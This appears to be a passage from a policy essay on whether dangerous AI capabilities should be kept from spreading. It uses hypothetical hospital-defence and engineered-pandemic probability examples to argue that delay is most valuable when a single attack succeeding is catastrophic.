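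Defenders also have to protect every target, because an attacker can choose any one of them. If each of 1,000 hospitals has an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding a campaign, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. Incomplete defence is still valuable when the damage grows with the number of victims. Losing only one of the 1,000 hospitals would be a good result for the country, even though it would be a tragedy for that hospital's patients. The same success rate could be unacceptable if one failure were enough to start a pandemic.

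### When one success is enough

Some capabilities may favour attack so heavily that no realistic preparation would be enough, and this is the best argument for nonproliferation. Suppose an engineered virus spreads before people feel ill and resists existing vaccines. Attackers try to release it 20 times a year, defences stop 99% of attempts, and each successful release kills ten million people. Each year there would be an 18% chance of at least one release and an expected death toll of two million. Keeping the capability from these attackers for one more year would prevent those two million expected deaths, even if nobody used the year to prepare.

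Toner's argument about falling costs still applies, because the capability would eventually become cheap enough to spread. But the case for nonproliferation doesn't require a permanent delay. Scientists might use the time to find a defence that nobody can describe today, and the delay would have been worthwhile even if they didn't. Developers could also avoid building such a capability, which Bernardi and colleagues list as one way to reduce risk. That would be easier for a specialised biological tool than for a general model, whose useful and dangerous skills tend to improve together.

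It is hard to know in advance which capabilities are this one-sided. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who proposes extraordinary restrictions to specify their limits, and a restriction on help with designing pandemic pathogens could meet that demand much better than a general ban on open-weight models. The same reasoning gives less support to strict limits on hacking skills, because most attacks do limited damage and each repaired system reduces the total damage. An attack that disabled a whole country's electricity supply would be an exception, and grid operators would have the least time to prepare if they waited until the capability appeared to secure their oldest equipment.
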